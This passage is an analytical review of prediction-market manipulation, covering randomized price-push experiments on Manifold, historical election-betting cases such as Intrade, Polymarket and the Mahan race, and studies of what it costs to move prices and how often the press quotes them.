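Experiments like these, along with case histories, led most researchers to regard the effects of such pushes as short-lived. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect beyond a brief transition. In 2026, Dai and colleagues still wrote that the documented attempts had only temporary effects on prices.

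Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on a much larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they assigned each of 817 Manifold markets with equal probability to one of three groups. In the first group they made a single purchase of Yes shares that raised the price by five percentage points, in the second they made a single purchase of No shares that lowered it by five, and in the third they did not trade. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, then once more after 60 days.

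They limited the sample to Yes/No questions that an outside event would settle by the end of 2025, which ruled out jokes such as "Will this market resolve above 50%?" Each market needed at least ten traders, because the public rarely pays attention to forecasts from smaller ones. It had to have been open for a week, since new markets are volatile, and to have at least 30 days left. They skipped questions closely related to one already in the sample, because pushing one price could move the other. They also left out any market where a five-point move in either direction would have cost 200 mana or more.

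That last rule kept the experiment affordable. Users could turn 100 mana into a one-dollar donation to charity, so no push cost more than $2. If the price is near 50% and no user has posted an offer, 200 mana is enough to make the push in a constant-product pool of up to about 1,900 shares of each kind. A trader who reversed the push in a pool of that size could expect to gain about 10 mana, or ten cents for charity.

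The average market had 27 traders and a total trading volume of 1,879 mana, about $19. Fewer than one in five of the pushed markets had any trades in the previous 24 hours. The most common subjects were artificial intelligence, with 103 questions, and US politics, with 50.

Before the experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi guessed that the gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down would shrink from 10 points to about 3 in a week, but after a week it was still 7.5 points. The table gives the gap after adjusting for each market's price just before the push, with a 95% interval calculated from the standard error.

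| Time since the push | Gap between the groups, in points | 95% interval | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days, all 817 markets | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |
| 60 days, the 771 still unresolved | 5.9 | 3.6 to 8.1 | 41% |

A gap of 5.6 points means that an average of 2.8 points of the original five were still in the price after two months. Most of the correction seems to have come early, with 25% of the push undone in the first week and only another 6% in the following three. Rasooly and Rozzi's model of cautious traders predicts this slowdown. But the intervals overlap too much to tell how much of the push was undone after the first week, or whether any was.

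Comparing the pushed markets with the untouched ones tests each direction separately. After a week, markets pushed up were about 4.4 points above the untouched ones, and markets pushed down were 3.1 points below. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). After 60 days, the markets pushed down were only 1.2 points below the untouched ones, which could also be chance. The evidence that the effects last two months therefore comes mainly from comparing the up group with the down group, as Rasooly and Rozzi had planned from the start.

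They also checked whether a push on one question had affected the price of another. They asked GPT-4 to flag related questions among those they had bet on within the same week, discarded a few bad matches, and kept only one question from each related set. That reduced the number of pushed markets from 556 to 482 and left the one-week gap at 7.5 points. Any remaining spillovers should cancel out on average because the direction of each push was random.

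A rush to donate mana near the end of the experiment may have slowed the correction of prices pushed in its last weeks, because donors had less left to bet with. Rasooly and Rozzi finished trading on 22 April 2024, according to their trial registration, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023, later updated). The next day, Manifold announced that it would cut the donation value of mana to a tenth, with a grace period that ended up lasting until 15 May. In the following week, the value of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than 200-fold. The rush can't explain the main result, since many of the pushes were months old by then.

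### Busy markets undid more of the push

Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that prices correct faster in markets with more traders, more activity, or an outside forecast to compare with the price. They grouped the markets by these features and measured how much of the push had reversed after a week.

| Split | Undone, busier or on Metaculus | Undone, the rest | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
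| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Number of traders, above or below the median | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Number of comments, above or below the median | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume, above or below the median | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but they are not independent evidence, because busy markets tend to have more traders, comments and volume. The Metaculus comparison rests on about 76 questions. Rasooly and Rozzi assigned the pushes at random but could not assign traders or Metaculus pages, so the splits don't show that recruiting more traders would speed up correction. Popular questions may be the ones people can easily look up.

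Prices recovered more in popular markets, but even in the quarter with the most traders (56 on average), only 37% of the push was gone after a week. Trading bots that look for mispriced questions do a large part of the trading on Manifold, and they didn't remove the pushes either.

A push might last for at least three reasons. Traders may not have looked at the market, they may have taken the new price for news, or they may have seen the error and decided that ten cents for charity wasn't worth the trouble. Rhode and Strumpf's linked markets gave them some way to tell belief from inattention, but the Manifold experiment has nothing equivalent. The 24-hour split suggests that inattention explains a lot, since pushes lasted longest in markets where no one had traded that day. The Metaculus result, if it is real, suggests that some traders also took their cue from the price, since an outside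 forecast would protect them from that.

### The same experiment with dollars

Manifold then gave the researchers a chance to repeat the test with money. In September 2024, it announced markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for US dollars at about one to one, less a 5% withdrawal fee. These markets used the same website and pricing formula.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the prices of 110 markets up or down at random. They moved prices by four points this time instead of five, because their first paper was already circulating and a string of five-point jumps might have looked suspicious. Only 69 markets qualified at the start, so they dropped the untouched control group. Their plan again excluded closely related questions and any that would close within 14 days or after 2026, but it set no minimum number of traders. The average market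 had about 14 traders, and at least one had a single trader. The average push cost $15.72, and the most expensive cost $175.

The gap between the two groups started at 8 points. It was 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so traders had undone 27% of the push in a day and 42% in six days. The day-six estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 7.5 points, which is too wide to show precisely how fast traders undid the push. Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets on 13 February 2025, the day data collection was due to end, so only 89 markets have a seventh day of prices. The gap in those markets was 3.5 points.

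Pushes seem to have been corrected faster in Sweepcash markets, which used dollars, than in mana markets, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, Rasooly and Rozzi found that the share undone was 51% for mana and 43% for Sweepcash. Play money is therefore probably not why the first set of pushes lasted. The follow-up is weaker evidence about larger stakes, because the rewards were still tiny. If the price started near 50%, someone who reversed a push that had cost $15.72 could expect to gain about 60 cents.

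### What kind of push, in what kind of market

Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate how vulnerable these markets are. They traded only once per market and in a fixed amount, whereas a real manipulator could push again whenever the price slipped back, vary the size of the trades, or post comments to support the new price. Their sample also excluded obscure questions that are probably easier to push than anything in it, such as one that closes in 2035 or one with four traders.

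A move from 40% to 45% looks ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show that a 30-point push would last as long. Rasooly and Rozzi doubt that it would.

The study also measured how long a push lasts, which doesn't show how much worse the forecast gets. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Moving a correct price by five points adds 0.0025 to the score on average, and the 2.8 points left after two months add about 0.0008. These effects would be too small to detect in a few hundred markets, even if every question had already resolved.

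Random pushes also harm forecasts less than deliberate ones. If a price is already 10 points too high, pushing it up by five worsens the expected score by 0.0125, while pushing it down by five improves it by 0.0075. Random pushes average these two effects, whereas manipulators like Deck's and Choo's can choose the harmful direction every time.

The largest open question is what happens in markets with much more money. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price push of a given size to last longer there, because undoing it would cost more and because other traders might take a very expensive trade as a sign that the buyer knows something. The opposing argument is that traders can earn more by correcting prices in a deeper market, which should attract better-informed traders, as in Hanson and Oprea's model.

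If the largest pools in the Manifold experiment were 100 times deeper, a five-point push near 50% would cost about $200. Reversing it would earn about $9.50 on average instead of ten cents, which is enough for somebody to try. But that trader would have to stake about $180 on a bet that loses everything half the time. If the pools were 100 times deeper again, the expected gain would be about $950 and the stake $18,000. Rasooly and Rozzi's prediction holds if the same few hobbyists are the only traders. The opposing argument holds only if richer traders arrive as the rewards grow, which they probably do for a presidential election but may not for a question few people have heard of.

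The experiments offer a little evidence for each side. In Iowa, the effects of the late trades lasted longer, even though the money in the winner market had grown from about $8,500 at the first trade to more than $70,000 at the last. That fits Rasooly and Rozzi's view, but it compares only five trades with six, and the late trades also moved the price more initially. On Manifold, prices reversed more of the push in markets with more trading, which supports the other side, but the 200-mana limit excluded every deep market.

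None of these experimenters varied depth at random. Manifold would suit such an experiment because anyone can add money to a question's pool. A researcher could enlarge the pools of a randomly chosen half of the markets, push all the prices by five points, and see which half's prices recover faster.

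## Recorded attempts to move prices in real markets

The experimenters on Manifold spent little and had nothing to gain from the price itself, but people who do can spend millions. Most known or suspected cases of such trading involve elections, where news outlets report candidates' prices.

### Party money in New York and Berlin

From the 1880s to the 1940s, New Yorkers bet heavily on presidential races. Newspapers printed the odds, which Americans often treated as election forecasts before modern polling. The papers accused party managers of betting on their own candidate to make him look likely to win. Rhode and Strumpf studied these episodes alongside their experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets. They found that the odds usually moved at first but soon returned to about their earlier level.

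The same pattern appeared on the exchange TradeSports in October 2004. Someone sold contracts on George W. Bush's re-election until the price fell from about 54% to 10%, and it recovered the same day. No campaign news could explain a 44-point fall, and many people were following the race, so other traders could easily decide to buy. The older episodes are harder to judge because newspapers usually quoted odds once a day, which hides any push that lasted a few hours, and reporters who alleged manipulation may have relied only on a rival party's word.

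An email provides unusually direct evidence of intent to move prices before the Berlin state election of October 1999. The newspaper Der Tagesspiegel was publishing prices from a market in parties' vote shares. The Free Democrats, a small liberal party, stood at a little over 4%, and parties generally need 5% to win seats. In a 2004 paper, the economists Jan Hansen, Carsten Schmidt and Martin Strobel quoted the email, which asked party members to buy Free Democrat shares because many readers took the prices for an opinion poll. They also found signs of manipulation in data from two separate markets. The party won 2.2% of the vote. Its price was already nearly double that when the email was written, so members' purchases made the forecast less accurate.

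This didn't require rich Free Democrats, because each member could spend a little and treat the loss as a campaign expense. Traders who bet against them for profit faced a group that didn't care about making money. The effort also had to last only until polling day.

### A third of the money on Romney

In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential race, one account on Intrade, an Irish exchange, placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found this in a record of every trade that identified traders only by number. The account lost nearly $4 million when Barack Obama won.

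During those weeks, Romney's price was several points higher on Intrade than on Betfair, a larger British exchange. Such a gap normally attracts traders who buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the other. But Betfair didn't accept American customers, and few people had money ready on both sites. The gap lasted much longer than the hours or days that Rhode and Strumpf had measured, even though this was Intrade's best-known question.

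Rothschild and Sethi thought the trader might have been trying to make Romney's chances look respectable, which could have helped donations and turnout. $4 million is small compared with a presidential campaign's advertising budget. They couldn't rule out that the trader expected Romney to win, or was insuring a business that would suffer if he did. Someone who expected Romney to win would have got better odds on Betfair, but an American might not have had access to it.

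### The French trader who was right

Large bets on Donald Trump raised suspicions of manipulation on Polymarket in October 2024. His price rose from about 50% to above 60% that month, while the best-known statistical models still had the race close to 50%. Fortune (2024) reported that four accounts had bet $28 million on him by 23 October. Polymarket found that one French national with long trading experience owned all four. The company said it had no evidence of manipulation and that he was betting on his own view of the election. He agreed not to open more accounts without telling the company.

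DL News questioned how useful Polymarket's forecast could be if one trader could skew a $2.6 billion market so far from other models. The trader, who called himself Théo, told the Wall Street Journal that he had no political motive. "My intent is just making money," he said, according to Fortune (2024).

His trading fits that explanation. Fortune (2024) found that one of his accounts made more than 450 separate bets against Kamala Harris in ten hours. Small orders give other people time to post new offers between purchases, so the buyer pays less and moves the price less. Someone who wanted a headline could have moved the price further with one large order. The pattern isn't conclusive, though, because a manipulator would also trade this way if he wanted the price change to look like a gradual shift in opinion.

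Trump won, and Lake (2024), in *A mystery Polymarket trader bet major money that Trump would win*, reported an early count of about $40 million in profit from the bets. Later estimates were about twice as high. The Wall Street Journal reported after the election that Théo had paid for private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, because he thought some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own choice. If so, he fits Siemroth's model, in which wealthy traders buy information because they have a lot at stake.

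His winnings are only weak evidence that the market's forecast was better than the models'. Suppose the right probability of a Trump win was either the market's 60% or the models' 50%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. A win is only 1.2 times as likely at 60% as at 50%, so Trump's victory raises the chance that the market was right from 50% to about 55%. The private polls are better evidence because they gave him a reason to disagree with the models before anyone knew the result.

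Whatever the right probability was, he had a large influence on the displayed price for weeks, and other traders didn't offset it. His case and the Romney case looked much alike in the last week of October, when both traders were pushing a Republican's price above other forecasts. A cap on large bets would have stopped both of them.

### A side market that paid out on the main market's price

A month before Théo's bets drew attention, some Polymarket traders had an unusually clear reason to push the price in the main presidential election market. A smaller Polymarket market settled on which side of a threshold that price was on when the smaller market closed on 6 September 2024, so its traders could win without being right about the election.

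Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports that users saw large sell orders and sudden swings in the main market, and accused wealthy traders of trying to flip its leader from Trump to Harris to win a $4 million pot. If that was the plan, it failed, because Trump still led that day. The largest trader, an account named DJTHolder, showed a loss of more than $52,000, under 2% of the $2.9 million in its wallet. Protos does not establish that the alleged push caused the loss, and the account's name would be unusual for someone betting against Trump.

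The scheme was tempting because the expected loss from moving the price could be small compared with the alleged pot. Suppose Harris's true chance was 49%, and a trader had to buy $10 million of her shares at an average price of 51 cents to put her in front. He would get 19.6 million shares, each worth two cents less on average than he paid, for an expected loss of about $390,000, or a tenth of the pot. Moving the price costs little when it is already close to the threshold, but he would still have to risk $10 million or find a way to sell the shares afterwards.

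The attempt may have failed because the counterparties to the side bet had the same sum at stake, and so had as much reason to spend money holding the price where it was. In most of the other cases, someone trying to move the price faces only people who hope to earn a small profit by correcting it, whereas here he would have faced people who stood to lose millions if they didn't.

The episode is also hard to classify as either price manipulation or settlement manipulation, since the price of one contract decided who got paid on another. Settling on an average price, as Polymarket later did for its Bitcoin contracts, would have forced whoever pushed the price up to keep it there for longer.

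### $44,000 on Matt Mahan

All these markets drew national attention and a lot of money, but the race for governor of California drew much less in early 2026. Matt Mahan, the Democratic mayor of San José, entered it on 29 January with less than 5% support in polls. A Polymarket account called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 on contracts that paid if he won, and his displayed chance of winning rose to 96%, according to bangkokbiznews. The price then fell gradually as other traders bought the opposite side. Meanwhile, the New York Post and the California Post reported a surge of support for Mahan, and social media accounts with large followings spread the figure without mentioning that one trader had produced it.

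The local outlet San José Spotlight (2026) reported a lower peak for Mahan's odds, at 36% on Polymarket on the day he entered the race and 33% on Kalshi the day after. The table shows these odds beside later ones, including a second rise in March that Francia (2026) described in *Mahan Hits 26% on Prediction Markets While Polling at 3% Statewide*.

| Date | What the contract paid on | Polymarket | Kalshi |
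|---|---|---|---|
| After he entered, no exact date given | Mahan becomes governor | 96% | |
| 29 and 30 January, highest reading on each | Mahan becomes governor | 36% | 33% |
| 13 March | Mahan becomes governor | 8% | 13% |
| 17 March | Mahan gets through the June primary | 32% | 19% |

Both peaks could be correct. A buyer who takes every offer in a nearly empty order book can push the last trade to 96 cents, and Polymarket may then display that price. A chart that samples prices hourly or daily could easily miss that trade. The 96% figure may also come from a different contract or be a mistake.

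A list of traders in Accrue's *Will Matt Mahan win the California Governor Election in 2026?* suggests that the price of Yes spiked to about 96% only briefly, if at all. The largest No position listed is 7,000 shares, bought at an average of 65 cents, which implies a Yes price of about 35%. None of the No buyers whose prices are listed paid less than 65 cents, although No would have cost about 4 cents if Yes had stayed near 96%. The list is too short to settle the question, but anyone could check the public record of trades.

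Nobody has established how long the push lasted either. bangkokbiznews reports only that the price fell gradually. The two dated Polymarket readings are six weeks apart, and a candidate who fails to rise in the polls would lose ground over that time anyway. As a rough comparison, Mahan's price also fell on Kalshi, from 33% to 13%. If Fine-Tributary traded only on Polymarket, much of the January rise may have come from the news that Mahan was running. But the readings also fit the possibility that Kalshi's traders copied the Polymarket price, which would have spread the push to a second exchange.

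#### Was the price wrong?

The 96% price was certainly wrong, but a price well above Mahan's poll numbers was not necessarily wrong, because a poll measures current support and the contract pays on the result. Jack Such, a Kalshi spokesman, told San José Spotlight that Mahan's buyers probably expected his support to grow. Mahan had rich backers in Silicon Valley. California's primary also advances the top two candidates regardless of party, so he could have advanced from a crowded field with a modest share of the vote.

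The March rise is harder to justify. The price of Mahan advancing from the primary rose from 14% to 26% in three days, and Francia found no event that explained it, except perhaps a $1 million donation. Mahan was at exactly 3% in three polls. No one has identified a single large buyer, and a group of enthusiastic small buyers would have had the same effect.

The gap between the two exchanges that week is more informative than the gap with the polls. Someone who bought Yes on Kalshi at 19 cents and No on Polymarket at 68 cents would have paid 87 cents for a guaranteed dollar, a 15% return in eleven weeks before fees, without needing any opinion about Mahan. Either those prices were available for only a handful of shares, or too few people had accounts and spare money on both sites to close the gap. The Romney price on Intrade had stayed high for similar reasons.

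Mahan's contract eventually fell to zero.

#### What an automated market maker would have changed

On Polymarket's order book, Fine-Tributary's money went to traders who had already posted offers to sell. When the price was most wrong, other traders could earn almost nothing by correcting it unless someone was still bidding close to 96 cents.

Suppose instead that a sponsor had opened an LMSR at 4%, and that 4% was the right probability. For $44,000 to push the price to 96%, b would have to be about 13,800, and the buyer would receive about 88,000 Yes shares. The market maker would then sell No shares starting at 4 cents. A trader who bought them until the Yes price returned to 4% would pay $44,000 for 88,000 shares and expect a profit of about $40,500, so nearly all the first buyer's money would go to the trader who corrected the price. The sponsor would expect to lose at most about $2,300,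 but could lose up to about $44,600 if Mahan won.

The false price would still appear until someone noticed it. To stop $44,000 from lifting the price above 9%, b would have to be about 823,000, and the sponsor would expect to lose up to $138,000, or $2.6 million in the worst case. So a small subsidy could have made correcting the price worth someone's time, but it couldn't have prevented the headline. A platform could do more to prevent such headlines by showing an average price over the past day, or by not displaying a percentage when the order book is nearly empty.

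#### Why someone might have done it

Fine-Tributary hasn't explained the purchase. The trader may have been a supporter, a gambler who didn't realize how few offers there were, or someone hoping that publicity would let him sell at a profit. The timing fits a supporter. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Breen, in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*, that the danger of false momentum is probably greatest early in a primary, when several candidates are competing to become one faction's choice. He sees less evidence that probabilities sway voters once only two candidates are left.

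Campaigns cite favourable prices. Eric Swalwell, another Democrat in the same race, told an audience in March that he led "every poll, every predictive market". Breen stresses that this doesn't suggest manipulation. But if candidates quote prices to donors, a purchase that improves the price has some value to a campaign even if the contract loses.

When the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission tried to keep Kalshi from offering contracts on control of Congress, it argued that prices could create a false impression of a candidate's chances and affect fundraising and turnout. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the agency hadn't shown enough concrete evidence, and refused to suspend the lower court's ruling for Kalshi. The judges added that evidence of campaigns urging supporters to buy, or of prices confusing voters about who could win, might change the analysis. The Berlin email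 is evidence of a campaign urging supporters to buy, though from another country. The Mahan episode shows that newspapers will repeat a false price, but it doesn't show whether voters believed it.

When people do believe a price, they may distrust a result that contradicts it, as in the Los Angeles mayoral race that June. Spencer Pratt, a reality television star, had a high probability on prediction markets before the first round but finished third. Some of his supporters then cited the earlier odds as a sign that the election had been rigged, according to bangkokbiznews.

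### False polls and candidates' own bets

A person can also move a price by giving traders false information. In 2026, a 21-year-old named Prakash invented a polling firm called Median Strategies and released made-up polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. The California Post published the Los Angeles numbers. The American Prospect compared the poll to a stock fraud in which a promoter buys cheaply, spreads a false story and sells to the people who believe it. Someone could have profited this way, but nobody has shown that anyone did. Prakash told NPR (*What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026) that no one had placed bets on those races, and declined to discuss his reasons.

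A false poll costs almost nothing to publish, and it reaches the traders who would otherwise correct the price. Heavy buying leaves other traders wondering whether the buyer knows something, but a poll gives them a specific reason to agree with the manipulator, so they may push the price up themselves. The effect should disappear once the poll is exposed as false, which can't happen to a trade.

Candidates have also traded on their own races. In August 2026, Kalshi disclosed that it had fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican running for Congress in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race (Levy, 2026, *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races*). Exchanges treat this as insider trading, but it could equally be an attempt to look stronger, like that of the politicians who once bet on themselves in New York. A small purchase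 might be enough to do this, since *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) found in August 2026 that 87% of congressional markets held less than $10,000.

### What the cases leave out

Except in Berlin, where an email survives, observers have had to guess at the traders' motives from their trades, and they sometimes guess wrong. In November 2026, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the trader had a long history of other bets, which suggested more ordinary explanations than inside knowledge. Observers can misread a suspected attempt to move a price in the same way, because a large purchase looks much more suspicious on its own than among hundreds of others. Platforms have some of the missing information, such as who owns which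 accounts. KAZU's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) indicates that Polymarket alone has looked into far more episodes than the few described here.

The famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because people mostly notice pushes that are large, sudden or out of line with polls. A trader who moves an obscure question by five points, as Rasooly and Rozzi did several hundred times, attracts no attention whether he succeeds or fails. The record leaves out both outcomes, so it could make manipulation look either easier or harder than it is. Other traders probably also correct large, sudden pushes fastest, so the quick recoveries of 2004 and of the old New York markets are a poor guide to how long the effect of a less noticeable push lasts.

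These cases had no control group, so observers had to use some other forecast to estimate what the price would have been without the trader. In the Romney case, Betfair's price was a reasonable estimate because its traders were betting on the same event at the same time. In Théo's case, observers used statistical models, but he believed the models were wrong and had paid for polls to check them. In the Mahan case, they used Kalshi's price, which may have followed Polymarket's. Each comparison depends on the other forecast being independent of the trader and at least as good as the price he moved.

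## How much money moves prices on Polymarket and Kalshi now

Most markets are very different from the few closely watched races where people have noticed attempts to move the price. Several researchers have measured how much money it takes to move prices in thousands of ordinary markets. Some add up what it would cost to buy through the offers in an order book at one moment. Others use completed trades to estimate how far the price usually moved for each dollar of buying. Estimates for a move of five percentage points range from under $100 to more than $100,000, mainly because the studies cover different markets.

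### A hundred dollars in a congressional market

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races on Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's separate exchange for US users, as they stood on 10 August. Traders had bet $133 million, an average of about $18,000 per market, but on Kalshi 95% of the money went to 50 of the 470 seats. The platforms had offered only 463 such markets in 2024. Many of the new ones are about turnout, endorsements or the margin of victory, and few people trade them.

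Volume was below $10,000 in 87% of markets. In 69% of those with a current order book, $100 would have moved the price by five cents or more. The Collective gives both figures in its section on Polymarket, so they probably describe that platform's 2,600 or so markets and not all 7,466. It doesn't say whether it measured the last traded price or the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers. If those offers are ten cents apart, a single purchase can put the last traded price five cents above the midpoint.

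An automated market maker could provide this much depth cheaply. When b is about 950, moving an LMSR price from 50% to 55% costs a trader $100, and the sponsor can lose at most about $660. Sponsors could have guaranteed that depth in 1,500 congressional markets with a worst-case total loss of about $1 million.

On Polymarket, 39,820 wallets had traded on congressional races. The top 1%, about 400 wallets, made 68% of the volume, and the top ten made 17%. One person can own several wallets, so trading may be even more concentrated. But the Collective counted both the trader who posted an offer and the one who accepted it, so a firm that quotes prices everywhere looks like a large bettor. The ten largest wallets had traded on 426 of the 470 seats, which seems more typical of such firms than of partisans backing a candidate.

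Trading is similarly concentrated across the whole platform. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) compiles all 1.2 billion trade records from the first version of Polymarket's order-book exchange, from November 2022 to April 2026. The top 1% of wallets that posted offers accounted for 84% of the volume on that side, and the top 1% of wallets that accepted offers accounted for 70% on theirs.

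Individual markets are less concentrated. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026, the 100 with the most trading and 500 chosen at random from those with at least 100 trades in four weeks. In the median market, the wallets posting offers were as concentrated as if 32 wallets had shared the business equally. In a tenth of the markets that number was about eight or fewer, and in the most concentrated market it was between two and three.

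### What a five-point move costs in busier markets

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates the cost of moving prices from 173.7 million trades made in 2024 and 2025. For each kind of share, the paper fits a straight line relating price changes to net buying (dollars spent buying minus dollars from selling), leaving out periods of unusually large moves. The median estimate is that a five-cent rise would take about $21,800 of net buying, based on prices usually rising about 2.3 cents with each $10,000.

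| Subject | Median net buying that went with a five-point move |
|---|---|
| Culture | $6,800 |
| Technology | $8,144 |
| Politics | $20,750 |
| Cryptocurrency | $24,281 |
| Finance | $27,821 |
| Sports | $110,183 |

The median is more than 200 times the Collective's $100. Ibrahim and Zaki included only shares with 1,000 to 50,000 trades, which excludes most small congressional markets. They also found a clear relationship between buying and price in only 43% of the 11,898 kinds of share they tested, and the medians cover only those.

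The two methods also describe different ways of buying. The Collective's figure is what someone would pay to take the standing offers all at once. Ibrahim and Zaki's figure is closer to the cost of buying gradually while other people post new offers, so a trader who buys quickly at a quiet hour might move the same market for much less.

The cost of moving a price quickly depends partly on how the offers are spread across prices. Dubach found that the best price held only about 14% of the shares on offer at the ten best prices, with the rest spread fairly evenly over the other nine. The size of the best offer is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a five-cent move. In 9% of the markets, more than half the shares were at the best price, and anyone who bought them all could then have moved the price further with little more money.

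The largest markets are far harder to move. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared platforms in the last month of the 2024 presidential race, when the French trader Théo built a position reported at more than $30 million. Donald Trump's price averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, 2.4 points above Kalshi. If Théo caused the whole gap, moving the price by one point took more than $12 million. Crane and Strumpf don't attribute the gap to him. If Kalshi's traders were following Polymarket, his effect was larger than the gap.

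### When a moved price becomes news

Ibrahim and Zaki also measured how often the press quotes a price after it has moved, because a push does little harm if nobody outside the market sees it. They defined a dislocation as a price move of at least five points, more than 48 hours before the question resolved, that came with a burst of trading in the same direction. The burst had to rank in the top tenth of that market's previous 30 days. They found 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets. Most presumably had ordinary causes, such as news, but the method can't tell those from pushes.

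They then collected 6,990 English-language articles mentioning prediction markets. A language model picked out sentences that quoted odds, and two people checked a sample of 303. The researchers matched 918 sentences to a particular market. For each market, they calculated the share of articles on its subject that quoted its odds, and compared weeks with a dislocation to that market's other weeks. The share was about 33% higher in the three days after a dislocation. It was 46% higher in politics and doubled in sports, but did not rise consistently in technology.

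Journalists may not have been reacting to the price, since a debate or a court ruling can move a market and also give reporters a reason to quote it. When Ibrahim and Zaki left out articles from the same day as the move, some of which may have come before it, the rise was still 27%. They treat the result as an association because a shared cause could still explain it.

The best predictor of a citation was how much people had already traded in the market. An increase of one standard deviation in past volume multiplied the odds of a citation by 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the same increase in the size of the move. Busy markets are more expensive to push, so Ibrahim and Zaki combined the two facts in a ratio that they call epistemic leverage:

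epistemic leverage = median cost of a five-point move / share of such moves cited within seven days

They split the dislocations into five equal groups by the number of earlier trades.

| Earlier trades in the shares | Cost of a five-point move | Moves cited within seven days | Epistemic leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,981 | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| 1,981 to 3,292 | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
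| 3,292 to 5,802 | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| 5,802 to 11,808 | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| 11,808 to 49,967 | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

In the first row, someone would have to make about 180 pushes of $5,171 each to expect one citation. The cost of a push and its chance of being cited both rise more than tenfold down the table, so the expected cost per citation stays between $0.7 million and $1.0 million. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the thousands of obscure markets are less of a danger than the prominent ones newsrooms already follow, and that a campaign, an industry group or a government could afford this cost.

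The ratio overstates what a citation would cost a manipulator, because he receives shares for his money. If 50% is the right probability and he pushes an LMSR from 50% to 55%, he loses on average about 5% of what he pays. At that rate, he would lose between $33,000 and $48,000 on purchases of $0.7 million to $1.0 million. He might lose less if he sold the shares after the article appeared.

A manipulator could also improve his chances of being quoted by posting a screenshot of the price or choosing a subject that reporters are already writing about. The ratio was $455,000 for politics and $293,000 for culture, against $5.6 million for sports. The citation rates are averages over moves that, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to publicise. The $44,000 purchase that put Matt Mahan's false surge in the newspapers was about a twentieth of the general figure. Similar purchases may have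 gone unnoticed, so one success doesn't contradict the average, but the average is a poor guide to what a determined person would have to spend.

The table also leaves out the thinnest markets, because every group in it has at least 1,000 earlier trades. Newsrooms sometimes quote prices from very small markets. CNN, which became Kalshi's partner in December 2025, has used a Kalshi market with $16,000 traded. Ibrahim and Zaki left Kalshi out of their analysis because they could match only 13 sentences to its markets. Their data also end in 2025, before Polymarket partnered with the publisher of the Wall Street Journal in January 2026 and Kalshi partnered with Fox in March. If such deals double the rate at which reporters quote small markets, they halve the epistemic leverage there.

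### How much of a move lasts

When someone buys, the price usually rises and then partly falls back. Suppose a purchase lifts it from 50 to 52 cents, and it then settles at 51. The one-cent drop is the temporary impact, which occurs because the buyer used up the cheapest offers and other traders then replaced them. The remaining one-cent rise is the permanent impact. Economists usually attribute it to information, on the theory that other traders have changed their minds about the event.

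Qin and Yang separated permanent from temporary price moves in 6,223 Polymarket markets, using a statistical model that predicts each trade and price change from the five before it. In the median market, a typical burst of buying moved the price by 0.15 points permanently and 0.18 points temporarily. The median permanent share of the move was 45.5%, but it was below 25% in a quarter of markets and above 69% in another quarter.

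A lasting move doesn't prove that the buyer knew anything. Rasooly and Rozzi's purchases on Manifold carried no information, yet three-quarters of their effect remained a week later, so such a model might well have classed them as informed. The model also measures permanent impact over a handful of trades, which may take seconds in a busy market and a week in a quiet one, whereas their experiment measured it after a fixed time. The model is least reliable in thin markets, where a few erratic estimates pulled the average permanent impact up to about 45 times the median.

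All such estimates depend on knowing who started each trade. Dubach compared Polymarket's live public feed with the blockchain and found that the buyer or seller inferred from the feed was wrong about 40% of the time. With the corrected data, the estimated effect of buying on the price changed sign in 60% of the comparable markets in one week and 43% in the next. Qin and Yang avoided this problem by using blockchain data, as did Ibrahim and Zaki. Kalshi doesn't publicly link trades to accounts, so outsiders can't study its large traders unless the company shares its data.

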